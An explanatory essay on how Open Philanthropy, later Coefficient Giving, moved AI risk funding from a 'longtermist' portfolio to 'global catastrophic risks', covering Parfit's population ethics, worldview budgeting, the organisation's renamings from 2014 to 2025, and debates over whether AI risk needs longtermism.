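# From longtermist cause to global catastrophic risk: how AI risk was reclassified as timelines shortened

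## Longtermism, global catastrophic risk and worldview buckets

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill most or all of humanity, or permanently deprive people of control over their future. Much of the charitable money for reducing that danger has come from Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) reported in *The case for strong longtermism* that no other major foundation then treated AI safety and governance as a key focus, and that Open Philanthropy spent under $30 million a year on them. For years it filed this work under longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. In 2023 it renamed that portfolio Global Catastrophic Risks.

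A donor can have two different reasons to fund work on preventing catastrophes. A catastrophe would kill people alive now, and it might also prevent all later generations from existing. How much weight each reason deserves is a question in moral philosophy, and most of the terms used in the dispute come from that field.

### A war that kills 99%, and a war that kills everyone

The standard illustration comes from the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared three outcomes, which the Effective Altruism Forum article *Derek Parfit* gives as peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's existing population, and a nuclear war that kills all of it. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the 99% war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was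 much larger.

The disagreement comes from whether to count people who have not yet been born. About 8 billion people are alive today. A war that killed 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill 80 million more. If only deaths among the living matter, extinction adds about 1% to the loss. If future people also count, and the 80 million survivors of the smaller war would have rebuilt, extinction also prevents all the lives that would have followed. The lowest of the three estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use, in which humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, is 100 trillion future lives, more than 12,000 times the death toll of the 99% war.

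Both wars are global catastrophes. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The 100% war is therefore an existential catastrophe, while the 99% war is one only if the survivors never recover. A catastrophe can be existential without killing everyone. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian ruler who uses an AI police force and army to make rebellion impossible, then hands power to an AI successor with the same ideology. Many people might live under that regime for a very long time.

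Near-termism gives priority to benefits for people or animals living now or soon. A near-termist can care a great deal about preventing a global catastrophe that kills 7.92 billion people, but has no grounds for treating extinction as thousands of times worse than the 99% war. Strong longtermism makes the long-term future the top priority, and Greaves and MacAskill take that future to begin roughly a century from now. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, argues for strong longtermism on the grounds that an astronomical number of people could live in the future and that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens.

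### Does longtermism need the total view?

The easiest way to agree with Parfit about the two wars is to hold the total view, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, including people not yet born. On this view, a happy person never being born counts as a loss, even though nobody experiences it.

Many people find this hard to accept, and Parfit himself saw the problem. He compared ten billion people who all live as well as the luckiest people alive today with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If every worthwhile life adds value and the value has no limit, the second population is better than the first if it is large enough. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He tried several ways to avoid it, including the rule that no number of mediocre lives could equal one blissful life, but found that each led to another implausible result.

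Person-affecting views avoid the problem by holding that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. In the version most relevant here, only people who exist now count. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper describes the general attitude as caring "about making lives good but not about making good lives". Someone with that attitude will not see the missing future generations as much of a loss, and will judge the 100% war to be only slightly worse than the 99% one.

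Longtermism does not depend on the total view, mainly because of AI. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI catastrophe need not reduce the number of beings in the future. A superintelligent system that seized control could copy itself indefinitely, and more resources would serve a wide range of its possible goals, which gives it a motive to settle other planets and keep a large workforce. The workers might be AI systems with moral status of their own or, under a human dictator's successor, human followers. The catastrophe would then matter because of how well these beings' lives go. Southan (2022), summarising a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, describes the aim as improving average wellbeing in a future population of large and roughly fixed size, which does not depend on the claim that extra lives are good in themselves. Longtermism can also appeal to someone who is unsure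 what is valuable but wants civilisation to survive in good enough shape to find out.

These arguments should persuade someone who thinks that future people matter if they are going to exist anyway, but not someone who thinks that only people alive today count. On the latter view, better lives in the year 2500 matter no more than additional ones. Parfit's Non-Identity Problem is an awkward case in between. Large events change who meets whom and which children are born, so most people in a bad future would not have existed in the good one, and it is hard to say that the bad future is worse *for them*. Longtermism therefore requires some concern for people who do not exist yet, though it does not require the total view.

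### Why Open Philanthropy divided its money

Philanthropists have to decide where to give even if they remain unsure after reading these arguments. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and later chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had earlier co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence that they help people cheaply. His *Worldview Diversification* (2016) considered how to compare such charities with less conventional causes. It used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These include beliefs about facts, morality, and method, such as how far to trust a calculation with badly grounded numbers. The three kinds of belief are often hard to separate, and this difficulty was later central to deciding where AI risk belonged.

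His worked example compared bed nets with campaigns for caged hens. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets, could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at one cent each. Someone who values a hen-year as highly as a human year must conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. The campaigns still do 100 times as much good if a human year is worth 100 hen-years, but they do none if chickens do not suffer in a morally relevant way. Almost no answer makes the two causes equally good, so a funder who acts on a single best guess will put everything into one of them.

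Karnofsky first replied that giving has diminishing returns. He guessed that in fields such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose that a given sum does five units of good under the best of ten worldviews and one unit under each of the others. Spending ten such sums on the best worldview produces ten units, while spending one on each produces fourteen. Karnofsky acknowledged that this works only if the worldviews offer roughly similar value, and a convinced longtermist will say that they do not. He also argued from fairness. If people with different values made an agreement before knowing which of them would be rich, they might well agree that whoever ends up with a fortune should put some of it into the causes that matter most to the others. The rich person would lose perhaps half of what the money could have done according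 to his own values, and everyone else would gain far more. Karnofsky did not think either argument applied to a person who gives $100 a year, or to a donor who is highly confident that one cause is best.

Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, turned the attitude into a budget plan. A worldview bucket is a share of the budget reserved for what one worldview ranks highest. Under the plan, Open Philanthropy would compare a grant with the last dollar it would otherwise spend from the same bucket, instead of seeking one benchmark for all causes. An AI grant would then have to beat the marginal longtermist grant and no longer have to beat bed nets.

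Karnofsky showed that if a funder converts everything into common units and weights each worldview by its probability, the answer can depend on the unit. Suppose a funder thinks it at least 10% likely that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human, and otherwise thinks that chickens count for little or nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken is then worth at least 0.1% of a person, which is probably enough to send a great deal of money to chickens, given how cheaply they can be helped. But if the unit is chicken lives, a human is worth an astronomical number of them on the view that chickens barely matter, so even a 10% credence in that view is enough to favour helping humans. Karnofsky found it more natural to measure in human lives but knew of no principle for choosing that unit. He also had a practical worry that if the organisation committed entirely to longtermism, it would rarely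 be able to observe whether its grants had worked and would learn little from them.

The 2018 plan worked mainly with three worldviews. Longtermists judge grants by how much they raise the odds of a good long-term future for civilisation. Near-termists with a human-centred view look for the greatest improvement in human lives over a shorter period and in effect give animals no weight. Near-termists with an animal-inclusive view consider the same shorter period but count most relevant species of fish, birds and mammals for at least 1% as much as humans. Longtermists can also be human-centred or animal-inclusive, but Karnofsky thought the two groups would fund nearly the same things, so he merged them. He expected to recommend at least half of all available capital for longtermist giving and about 10% for "straightforward charity", which for the time being meant GiveWell's recommendations.

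### Why AI risk went into the longtermist bucket

In September 2016, Karnofsky put potential risks from advanced AI first on the list in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*. The 2018 post for Open Philanthropy then named AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness among the areas that longtermist money would fund.

His reasons for giving longtermism a large share were partly moral and partly factual. He doubted the moral case, since his intuition was that improving the lives of people who will exist anyway matters far more than making a large future population possible. But he put the chance that he would change his mind at "easily over 10%", and thought he might come to believe that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than a count of lives saved today would suggest. He also thought that if Open Philanthropy was right about transformative AI (AI that changes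 the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did), now was an unusually good time to affect the long run, and that other philanthropists were mostly neglecting the opportunity.

The same post already allowed that the case for reducing global catastrophic risks might not need longtermism. Karnofsky wrote in a parenthesis that a large enough reduction in these risks could be worth it "for the current generation alone". Later in the post, he called it a distinct possibility that the near-termist, human-centred worldview alone could justify some of this work. He gave no numbers and did not single out AI in either remark, but both apply to AI because the post treats it as a global catastrophic risk.

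A near-termist bucket could also have funded AI work, since each bucket was free to fund whatever did best by its own standard. Listing AI under longtermism was therefore a judgement about which standard would favour it, and the near-termist standard was looser than the name suggests. One version counted good that people could in principle observe within about 50 years. Another counted future generations too, but capped their total weight at 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. The real obstacle was the other half of near-termism as Karnofsky described it, a suspicion of radical conclusions that rest on speculation about the long-term future.

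By October 2021 he was describing AI as much less remote. In the New York Times' *Transcript* (2021) of his conversation with the journalist Ezra Klein, he explains longtermism as concern for what might still matter in a billion years, then says that if the right kind of AI arrives this century, "the timescales have collapsed". The predictions that mattered were now about the next few decades, but he still presented the work as longtermist because what happened in those decades could matter for billions of years.

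Rerunning Greaves and MacAskill's estimate without future people shows how much the case for AI work depended on the facts. They assume a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and they guess that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives at stake, each $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives, against 0.025 lives for $100 of bed nets. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, $100 of AI work saves 0.008 lives, about a third of what the nets achieve, so a donor who counts only the living should buy nets. But the 0.1% is deliberately cautious, and Greaves and MacAskill report that expert judgement tends to fall between 1% and 10%. At 1%, the same $100 saves 0.08 lives, about three times as many as nets. If the lives at stake are capped at 10 to 100 times the living population, as Karnofsky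 proposes, AI work does more good than nets even at 0.1%.

This calculation is crude because nobody has measured what $1 billion buys, and if the catastrophe comes late in the century, many people alive today will already have died of something else. It still shows that a donor who counts only people alive today can get opposite advice at 0.1% and at 1% without any change in values. AI risk may have been placed in the longtermist bucket because only longtermists had a reason to care about it, or because the probabilities and dates people believed in 2018 made it look like a poor use of money for anyone else. The history of its funding since then is a test of which explanation is right, and of whether a cause ever belongs to a moral view or only to the assumptions that support it at the time.

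## Open Philanthropy's changes of name, 2014 to 2025

Open Philanthropy usually gave a reason when it renamed something, and those reasons are some evidence of whether its views about morality or about AI had changed. However, an organisation may also drop a label because people keep misunderstanding it.

| Date | What changed its name | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The organisation | GiveWell Labs | Open Philanthropy Project |
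| 2021 | A portfolio | Near-termism | Global Health and Wellbeing |
| 2023 | A portfolio | Longtermism | Global Catastrophic Risks |
| 2023 | A grantmaking team | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
| October 2025 | The AI programme | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Navigating Transformative AI |
| November 2025 | The organisation | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |

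### Global catastrophic risks came first

GiveWell Labs was a GiveWell project to find less conventional giving opportunities. It grew into a partnership with Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Staff chose the name "Open Philanthropy" in 2014 to signal that they were open to many causes and unusually open about their reasoning. At the time, they published notes from nearly every conversation with experts, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

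"Global catastrophic risks" was one of the first headings Open Philanthropy used to sort causes. In a 2015 update, it described global catastrophic risks and US policy as two types of cause that it felt it knew well enough to fund. Its top goal for 2014 had been to make substantial commitments within both, which probably meant at least one staff member per cause for several years and $5–30 million a year. It ended up with a longer ranked list and smaller commitments. Biosecurity came first, followed by a group that included geoengineering, geomagnetic storms (solar disturbances that might damage power grids) and AI.

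Open Philanthropy had barely started its AI investigation. Staff had wanted to hear what mainstream computer scientists thought of arguments like those in the book *Superintelligence*, but paused when they learned that the Future of Life Institute was planning a conference on the subject. Two people attended on Open Philanthropy's behalf. An open letter that followed the conference convinced the organisation that many relevant experts saw real risks worth preparing for. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to the research, which left Open Philanthropy unsure how much room there was for another donor.

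To rank highly, a risk had to pose a substantial threat of massive global disruption to civilisation in the next century, and there had to be useful work on it that nobody else was funding. Both longtermists and people who care only about the living and their grandchildren could accept that test. Open Philanthropy did distinguish between time horizons when it discussed biosecurity in the update. Some measures would help against natural pandemics soon and against engineered ones later. The early benefits might make the long-run work easier to sustain, but they might also distract people from it. Open Philanthropy therefore knew in 2015 that the same grant could serve both purposes, and the category's name favoured neither.

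Karnofsky's 2018 budget plan divided the money by worldview and introduced longtermism as a category. AI and biosecurity stayed together, but their category now reflected a particular reason for funding them.

### Dropping "near-termism" in 2021

In mid-2021 Karnofsky asked Alexander Berger to join him as co-chief executive, and Open Philanthropy formally divided its work between them. Karnofsky kept AI, biosecurity, and the effort to get more people trying to safeguard the long-run future. Berger took global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, among other causes. The announcement also said that Berger's half would no longer be called "near-termism".

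Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for preferring "Global Health and Wellbeing" to "near-termism". The new name described the outcomes that the work aimed at, and the old one gave the false impression that the work did not value future generations. "Longtermism" has the opposite problem, since it can give the impression that a funder does not value people alive today. But Karnofsky's half kept that name, which came from moral philosophy, for another two years.

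The announcement listed three differences between the teams, only one of them moral. Berger's team, Global Health and Wellbeing, put more weight on evidence and track record, while the longtermist team often worked on problems where both were thin. Berger's team also expected recognisable results within about ten years, whereas some key premises of the longtermist work might not become clear for decades. The moral difference was that Berger's team judged grants by how much they increased health or wellbeing worldwide, while the longtermists judged them by how much they raised "the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future". Someone who moved AI out of the longtermist portfolio on moral grounds alone would still have had to explain how it met the other team's standards of evidence.

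### The footnote

On 10 May 2023 Open Philanthropy was still using the old name. Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, reported that about 70% of its funding through 2022 had gone to Global Health and Wellbeing and about 30% to the "longtermist portfolio". The main limit on longtermist spending had been a shortage of good grants, but the field had grown enough to use more money. The funders' available assets had lost almost half their value in 2022, so more money for one portfolio now meant less for the other. Berger promised a "house view" by the end of the year on how to divide assets "across worldviews", so he was still describing the division between the portfolios as one between worldviews.

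The name changed later that year. Berger became sole chief executive in July, after Karnofsky left the job to work on AI safety full-time. The organisation's official explanation for the new name is in a footnote to the following year's review, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024). The review linked to an older post about "longtermist" funding, and the footnote explained why the term no longer matched. Berger wrote that the new name better reflected the view that AI risk and biorisk "aren't only 'long-term' issues", because both "could threaten the lives of many people in the near future". Some staff, including Claire Zabel, had personal reasons for changing how they talked about the work.

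With the word "only", Berger added a reason for caring about AI and pandemics and kept the old one. A convinced longtermist could have written the same sentence, since longtermists also think it would be terrible for billions of living people to die.

The footnote also clears up an ambiguity. In ordinary English a long-term issue is one that will become serious later or can wait, but a longtermist can treat a danger three years away as the most urgent in the world. Karnofsky had made much the same point to Ezra Klein in 2021. Open Philanthropy could therefore have dropped the word because outsiders kept taking it to mean that the danger was remote, even if nobody on its staff had changed their mind. The footnote does make a factual claim, that many people could die in the near future, but it gives no probability or date and does not indicate whether Open Philanthropy thought this more likely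 in 2023 than in 2018.

Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its test for grants are better evidence of a change in substance. By April 2024, the description in *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios* no longer mentioned a long-lasting, positive future. It said that staff tended to ask how much a grant "reduces the chance of a catastrophic event that endangers billions of people".

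Taken literally, the new wording is a bigger change than the new name. It does not distinguish Parfit's war that kills 99% of people from his war that kills everyone, because both endanger billions. The old wording did, because survivors of the 99% war could still build a long future. The new wording also barely covers a permanent dictatorship that takes over without killing many people, which the old wording would have counted as a disaster.

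Probably no one meant it so literally. Open Philanthropy introduced both versions with "something like", and it copied the other two differences between the portfolios almost word for word from the 2021 version. The page kept the remark that key premises might not become clear "for decades or more", which is a little odd beside a danger in the near future. The main addition was a parenthesis explaining that teams find it hard to learn from preventing a catastrophe, because when they succeed nothing happens. The new page reads like an edit of the old one, meant to make the description acceptable to more readers. If Open Philanthropy had adopted a new moral view, it would probably have explained how it now regarded future generations.

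The team that recruits and trains people for this work also changed its name, from Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) to Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. The old name referred to effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In 2021 the team's aim had been to find more people who wanted to safeguard the long-run future. Under the new name, Open Philanthropy stated the aim as increasing "the number of people who aim to prevent catastrophic events". That description could fit a virologist or a civil servant who had never heard of longtermism. The page still referred to protecting the future of human civilisation, so the longtermist purpose remained, though less prominently.

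The new name also dropped "effective altruism". The movement's reputation had suffered after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by the prominent effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in late 2022 and its fraud came to light. This may have contributed to the change, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because the equivalent team in the other portfolio was still called Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing) at the time. Berger wrote in March 2024 that he wanted "a little more independence" from the effective altruism community and its brand, but he did not connect this with the renaming.

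### Why Berger planned to spend more

In the 2024 review, Open Philanthropy also announced that it aimed to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough grants. The first reason Berger gives for the increase is financial, although readers of the footnote and the budget might infer that the organisation was spending more because it had decided that AI threatened people alive today.

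Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of total future funding for this work by more than half. By default, it assumes that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of total spending, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to that total. For example, if people had expected a field to receive $30 billion and now expect $12 billion, the next dollar should accomplish 2.5 times as much as they had thought, because better projects remain unfunded.

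Open Philanthropy's losses also strengthened the case for grants to reduce catastrophic risks. By March 2024 its available assets were still about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. A funder with less money has to raise its bar, the minimum good it expects from a dollar. Berger thought that most health grants were close to the bar, while grants to reduce catastrophic risks were more spread out, with some far above it. Suppose a funder has $100 million of each kind above the bar, and that $60 million of the health grants but only $10 million of the others clear it by less than 10%. If the funder raises the bar by 10%, it cuts 60% of its health grants and 10% of the others.

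Berger reported that Open Philanthropy had roughly doubled the cost-effectiveness it required of Global Health and Wellbeing grants, to about one healthy life-year for every $50. It also cut its donations to GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million a year, their level in 2020. GiveWell had become good at attracting other large donors, so it had already funded many of its best opportunities.

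Berger's third consideration, which he called more complicated, was AI itself. AI was now often in the news, but few other philanthropists were funding work on it. Governments had started to write legislation and set up AI safety institutes, so grants could achieve more. Berger also said he had come to expect more transformative effects from AI. Of the three considerations, only this last point fits the footnote closely, and even here he wrote about how much AI would matter without saying for whom.

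The arguments from FTX and from falling assets do not depend on whose lives are at stake, so a strict longtermist and someone who cares only about the living could both accept them. They would have applied equally well under the portfolio's old name. The timing does not suggest that the name made much difference either. Grantmaking in this portfolio grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while it was still called longtermist, and in 2023 it had not yet increased much further. Open Philanthropy had also raised its bar for catastrophic-risk grants after the FTX collapse and decided to keep it there. Berger hoped to double spending without lowering the bar because the supply of grants above it had been growing by about 50% a year, enough to more than double in two years, though there were signs that this growth was slowing.

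Under a new budget rule that funded AI work purely for the sake of people alive today, Open Philanthropy could have asked whether an AI grant buys a healthy life-year for less than $50. Berger gave no such figure for catastrophic risks and described a separate bar for them. Even in November 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it tried to compare health and wellbeing grants in common terms but found formal calculations less useful for risks such as bioterrorism, where it relied more on intermediate goals and on ranking grants against one another.

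Staff could not have settled the budget by changing their philosophy because, as Berger pointed out, Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Tuna and Moskovitz decide what happens to their money. Both had recently become more involved.

### Two more names in the autumn of 2025

In March 2025, Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that AI timelines seemed to have shortened, and that whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster was a "central (and open) question". He also thought that the roughly $50 million committed to technical AI safety research in 2024 had been too little. Shorter timelines did not lead Open Philanthropy to rename the portfolio, which was still called Global Catastrophic Risks.

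The AI programme did get a new name that October, for almost the opposite reason. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explained that the old name, "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence", had led some people to think that the organisation opposed AI, or technological progress in general. The new name, "Navigating Transformative AI", was meant to correct this impression and leave room for work on AI's benefits. The vast majority of the programme's grants still aimed to prevent catastrophes, and the organisation said that it was not leaving any area or changing how it evaluated grants.

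The update defended the focus on catastrophes without mentioning future generations. Markets neglect the prevention of catastrophic AI risks because everyone benefits from prevention whether or not they pay for it. Competition gives companies a reason to underinvest in safety, and governments had been slow to respond. Economists make similar arguments about pollution, and these arguments apply whichever generation one cares about.

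But the new name also covers something that the 2023 test for grants left out. According to the update, some of the best opportunities might lie in realising very good outcomes from AI, which, according to a footnote, could also be called reducing the risk that humanity misses them. If humanity survives but misses those outcomes, no catastrophe has endangered billions of people, though a longtermist may still count a permanent loss as an existential catastrophe. Widening the programme in this direction counts against the view that Open Philanthropy moved steadily from the far future to the present during these years.

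Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, partly because it wanted to advise more donors. The change had little to do with moral philosophy. For most of its history the organisation had worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, and outsiders treated the two as the same thing. Other contributors had provided over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. People also often confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations, and "open" fitted less well after it dropped its practice of publishing nearly everything. Its leaders debated whether to change the name at a meeting in February 2025, and were prepared to keep the old one if they did not find one they loved. A naming agency suggested "Coefficient", after the number that multiplies whatever stands beside it.

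At the same time, the organisation turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join. Each fund has a page with featured grants and a list of the donors who agree to be named. A donor can now give to AI work without supporting Coefficient Giving's other work. The organisation said it would continue to divide its resources among several worldviews.

### How the funds fit together in 2026

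On its 2026 website, Coefficient Giving divides its work on global catastrophic risks among three funds. Two of them, Navigating Transformative AI and Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness, cover most of the work. *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes the third, which pays for work outside those two, such as research that applies to several risks, career support, and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. "Global Catastrophic Risks" replaced "Longtermism" as the name of the whole portfolio in 2023, but among the funds it is now the name only of the one for work outside AI and biosecurity.

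Coefficient Giving's management still reflects the old division. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the president, Emily Oehlsen, oversees global catastrophic risks, while Otis Reid leads global health and wellbeing. Berger wrote in the letter that the organisation still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

Some of the newer work spans the old division between longtermist and near-termist causes. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Coefficient Giving*, Caleb Watney, the first managing director of public policy, oversees both US AI policy and the Abundance and Growth Fund, which tries to speed up economic and scientific progress. In June, Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised a Coefficient Giving programme called Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI. It offers $10–30 million for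 research, policy and other work on how advances in AI will affect people's health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries, but is not meant for building new AI health tools. AI had been one of the areas for longtermist funding in 2018, and by 2026 it was also a subject for grants under Global Health and Wellbeing, the heading that had replaced near-termism.

In March 2024, Berger said he expected to revisit the division of money between the two portfolios before the end of 2026. As of early October 2026, Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published the result. It may have decided privately, or may still be working on it.

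The need to choose has since become less pressing because there is more money. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving reported that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by about 50% since the end of 2023 and that it was increasing spending across its portfolio. Its grants for technical AI safety grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The largest increase announced in 2026 was for global health. In July, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase in that year's commitment from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a one-off surge.

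Two announcements in September still followed the old division. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explained the increase in giving by saying that much more money for these causes would probably arrive in the next few years, and that charities needed time to prepare. The other said the organisation was urgently expanding its work on AI and biosecurity because transformative AI might arrive soon. Because both sides are growing, it is hard to tell which the organisation would cut if it had to choose.

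## Scott Alexander's argument that AI risk needs no longtermism

More than a year before Open Philanthropy renamed its longtermist portfolio, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) complained in an April post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, that the word "longtermism" rarely helped the effective altruism movement and might be hurting it. He argued that people can care about AI risk without accepting longtermism, and that longtermists rarely act differently from thoughtful people who plan only for the next century. The first claim is easy to defend, but the second is harder, and effective altruists were still arguing over it in 2025.

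### "You and everyone you know"

Alexander began with a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who had estimated from human biology when AI would become transformative. She put the chance at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. He concluded that for anyone under about 50, AI with the wrong goals "might kill you and everyone you know". The cutoff of 50 fits the forecast, since someone that age in 2022 will be 80 in 2052. He added that the average longtermist project on pandemics or nuclear war also tries to prevent a disaster in the next 10 to 30 years.

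Cotra, however, was forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, not whether it would kill anyone. The risk of death is the probability that it arrives multiplied by the chance that it then goes fatally wrong, and Alexander gave no figure for that chance. Someone who expects to live until 2052 has about a 5% risk of dying this way if the chance is 10%, and about a 0.5% risk if it is 1%.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, had published much the same argument two months earlier, with figures, and Alexander apologised for "accidentally plagiarizing him". Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, urged effective altruists to simplify their pitch to "Holy Shit, X-Risk" (existential risk). He thought it was enough to show that AI had at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, or that pandemics had at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate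 for AI was 10–20%. Nanda was also an example of the person Alexander had in mind. He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, had some sympathy for person-affecting views, and gave people alive today more weight than people in the distant future, but he still worked full-time on AI risk and thought his moral disagreements with longtermists had almost no bearing on what he should do.

Later in 2022 the journalist Matthew Yglesias made the same point by distinguishing facts from values. In Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, he imagined someone who studies a bed-net programme and discovers a new malaria parasite that is very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive. The discoverer would have to convince others that the parasite was real, but not of the moral outlook that had led to the study of bed nets. Effective altruists originally had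 to argue about values, because hardly anyone disputes that public health programmes save more lives than aquariums, and someone who gives to an aquarium would need a moral reason to change course. With AI, the controversial claim is that it may soon kill everyone, and almost anybody who believed this would want to stop it.

The parasite example is persuasive because the parasite is "very likely" to kill everyone. Karnofsky made this condition explicit in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, on his blog Cold Takes. He thought risks such as advanced AI were so large and so neglected that they would deserve attention even on much more modest estimates of how many people they might affect, but he was less sure about working on them if the risks were very small. A longtermist can accept a much lower probability. One commenter under Alexander's post argued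 that even a risk of one in a thousand over 30 years would leave AI among the most important problems for a longtermist, and that the arguments for much higher figures were brittle. By leaving out the year 30,000, Alexander avoids an argument about moral philosophy, but he then has to convince his listeners that the probability is high, which may be just as hard.

### When a threat arrives and when its costs fall

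Alexander contrasted people alive now, who might die, with their remote descendants in the year 30,000. Longtermists, however, had not claimed that the threat from AI would arrive that late. A near danger can still matter mainly because of its effect on the distant future. If AI kills everyone in 2040, 8 billion people die that year, but the loss of later generations continues for as long as humanity would otherwise have survived.

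The forecaster Eli Lifland thought the word "longtermism" caused much of the confusion. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland (2022) wrote that it makes people think of convoluted schemes to influence events a century away, whereas longtermists mostly care about the long-run effects of events that may be only 10 or 20 years away.

AI risk therefore remains a longtermist cause even when timelines shorten. If the expected date of a catastrophe moves from 2100 to 2035, nearly all future lives are still at stake. The number of living people at stake rises far more, because most people alive in 2022 will still be alive in 2035 but few will be in 2100. Lewis, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, noted that views which count only existing people have a fairly short time horizon for this reason, and are particularly sensitive to near-term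 risks. A nearer date gives people who hold these views a stronger reason to work on AI, and makes longtermists' existing reason more urgent.

"Existential risk" has a similar problem as a replacement label, because its definition also refers to the far future. Alexander used it to mean that everybody might die, but the term includes a permanent dictatorship that kills few people. A warning about "you and everyone you know" would not explain why that is so bad. "Global catastrophic risk", the term Open Philanthropy adopted in 2023, suits his purpose better because it does not refer to the long run.

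### The $30 million test

Alexander thought longtermism only rarely leads to different conclusions from "thoughtful short-termism". A longtermist might fund a tiny increase in economic growth that compounds over centuries, or a gradual change in a civilisation's values. But he seldom saw longtermists work on such projects unless the projects also had shorter-term effects. Most longtermists expected AI either to end civilisation or to solve most of its problems within 100 years, and were trying to influence which. Someone who planned only for those 100 years would do the same. That person would still be counting people not yet born, since most of the people alive in 2122 will have been born after Alexander wrote.

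Alexander had to invent an example in which longtermists and short-termists would clearly disagree. A donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is 10% as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so a short-termist has no preference, while a longtermist strongly prefers the chance to prevent the war. He thought real donors almost never face such a choice, because nobody can guarantee that a donation will lift a billion people out of poverty.

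Alexander's more realistic test compared AI work with charities like those GiveWell recommends, which could save 7,000 lives for about $30 million. With about 7 billion people at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is also worth 7,000 lives. A short-termist should therefore prefer AI work only if $30 million reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.0001 percentage points. A longtermist who also counts Greaves and MacAskill's 100 trillion future lives should prefer it even if the reduction is about 14,000 times smaller. The two donors disagree about grants whose effects fall between these thresholds, and Alexander was in effect claiming that few real grants do. His reasons were that nobody can reliably calculate such small probabilities and that $30 million would probably reduce the risk by much more than 0.0001 points.

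Neither reason is very secure. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, $30 million buys a reduction of only about 0.00003 points, so the two donors would disagree. If the risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, the same money buys 0.0003 points and they agree. Lifland pointed out that Alexander's threshold is equivalent to $3 billion for 0.01 points. A proposed fund was looking for projects that would achieve this for between $100 million and $1 billion. The upper figure is only three times better than the threshold, a difference Lifland considered well within the margin of error. A commenter added that the fund's target was no evidence that such projects exist. Lifland also objected that people cannot avoid very small probabilities. A day's work by an average AI safety researcher presumably changes the odds of extinction by 0.0001 points or less, and somebody still has to decide whether it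 is worth doing.

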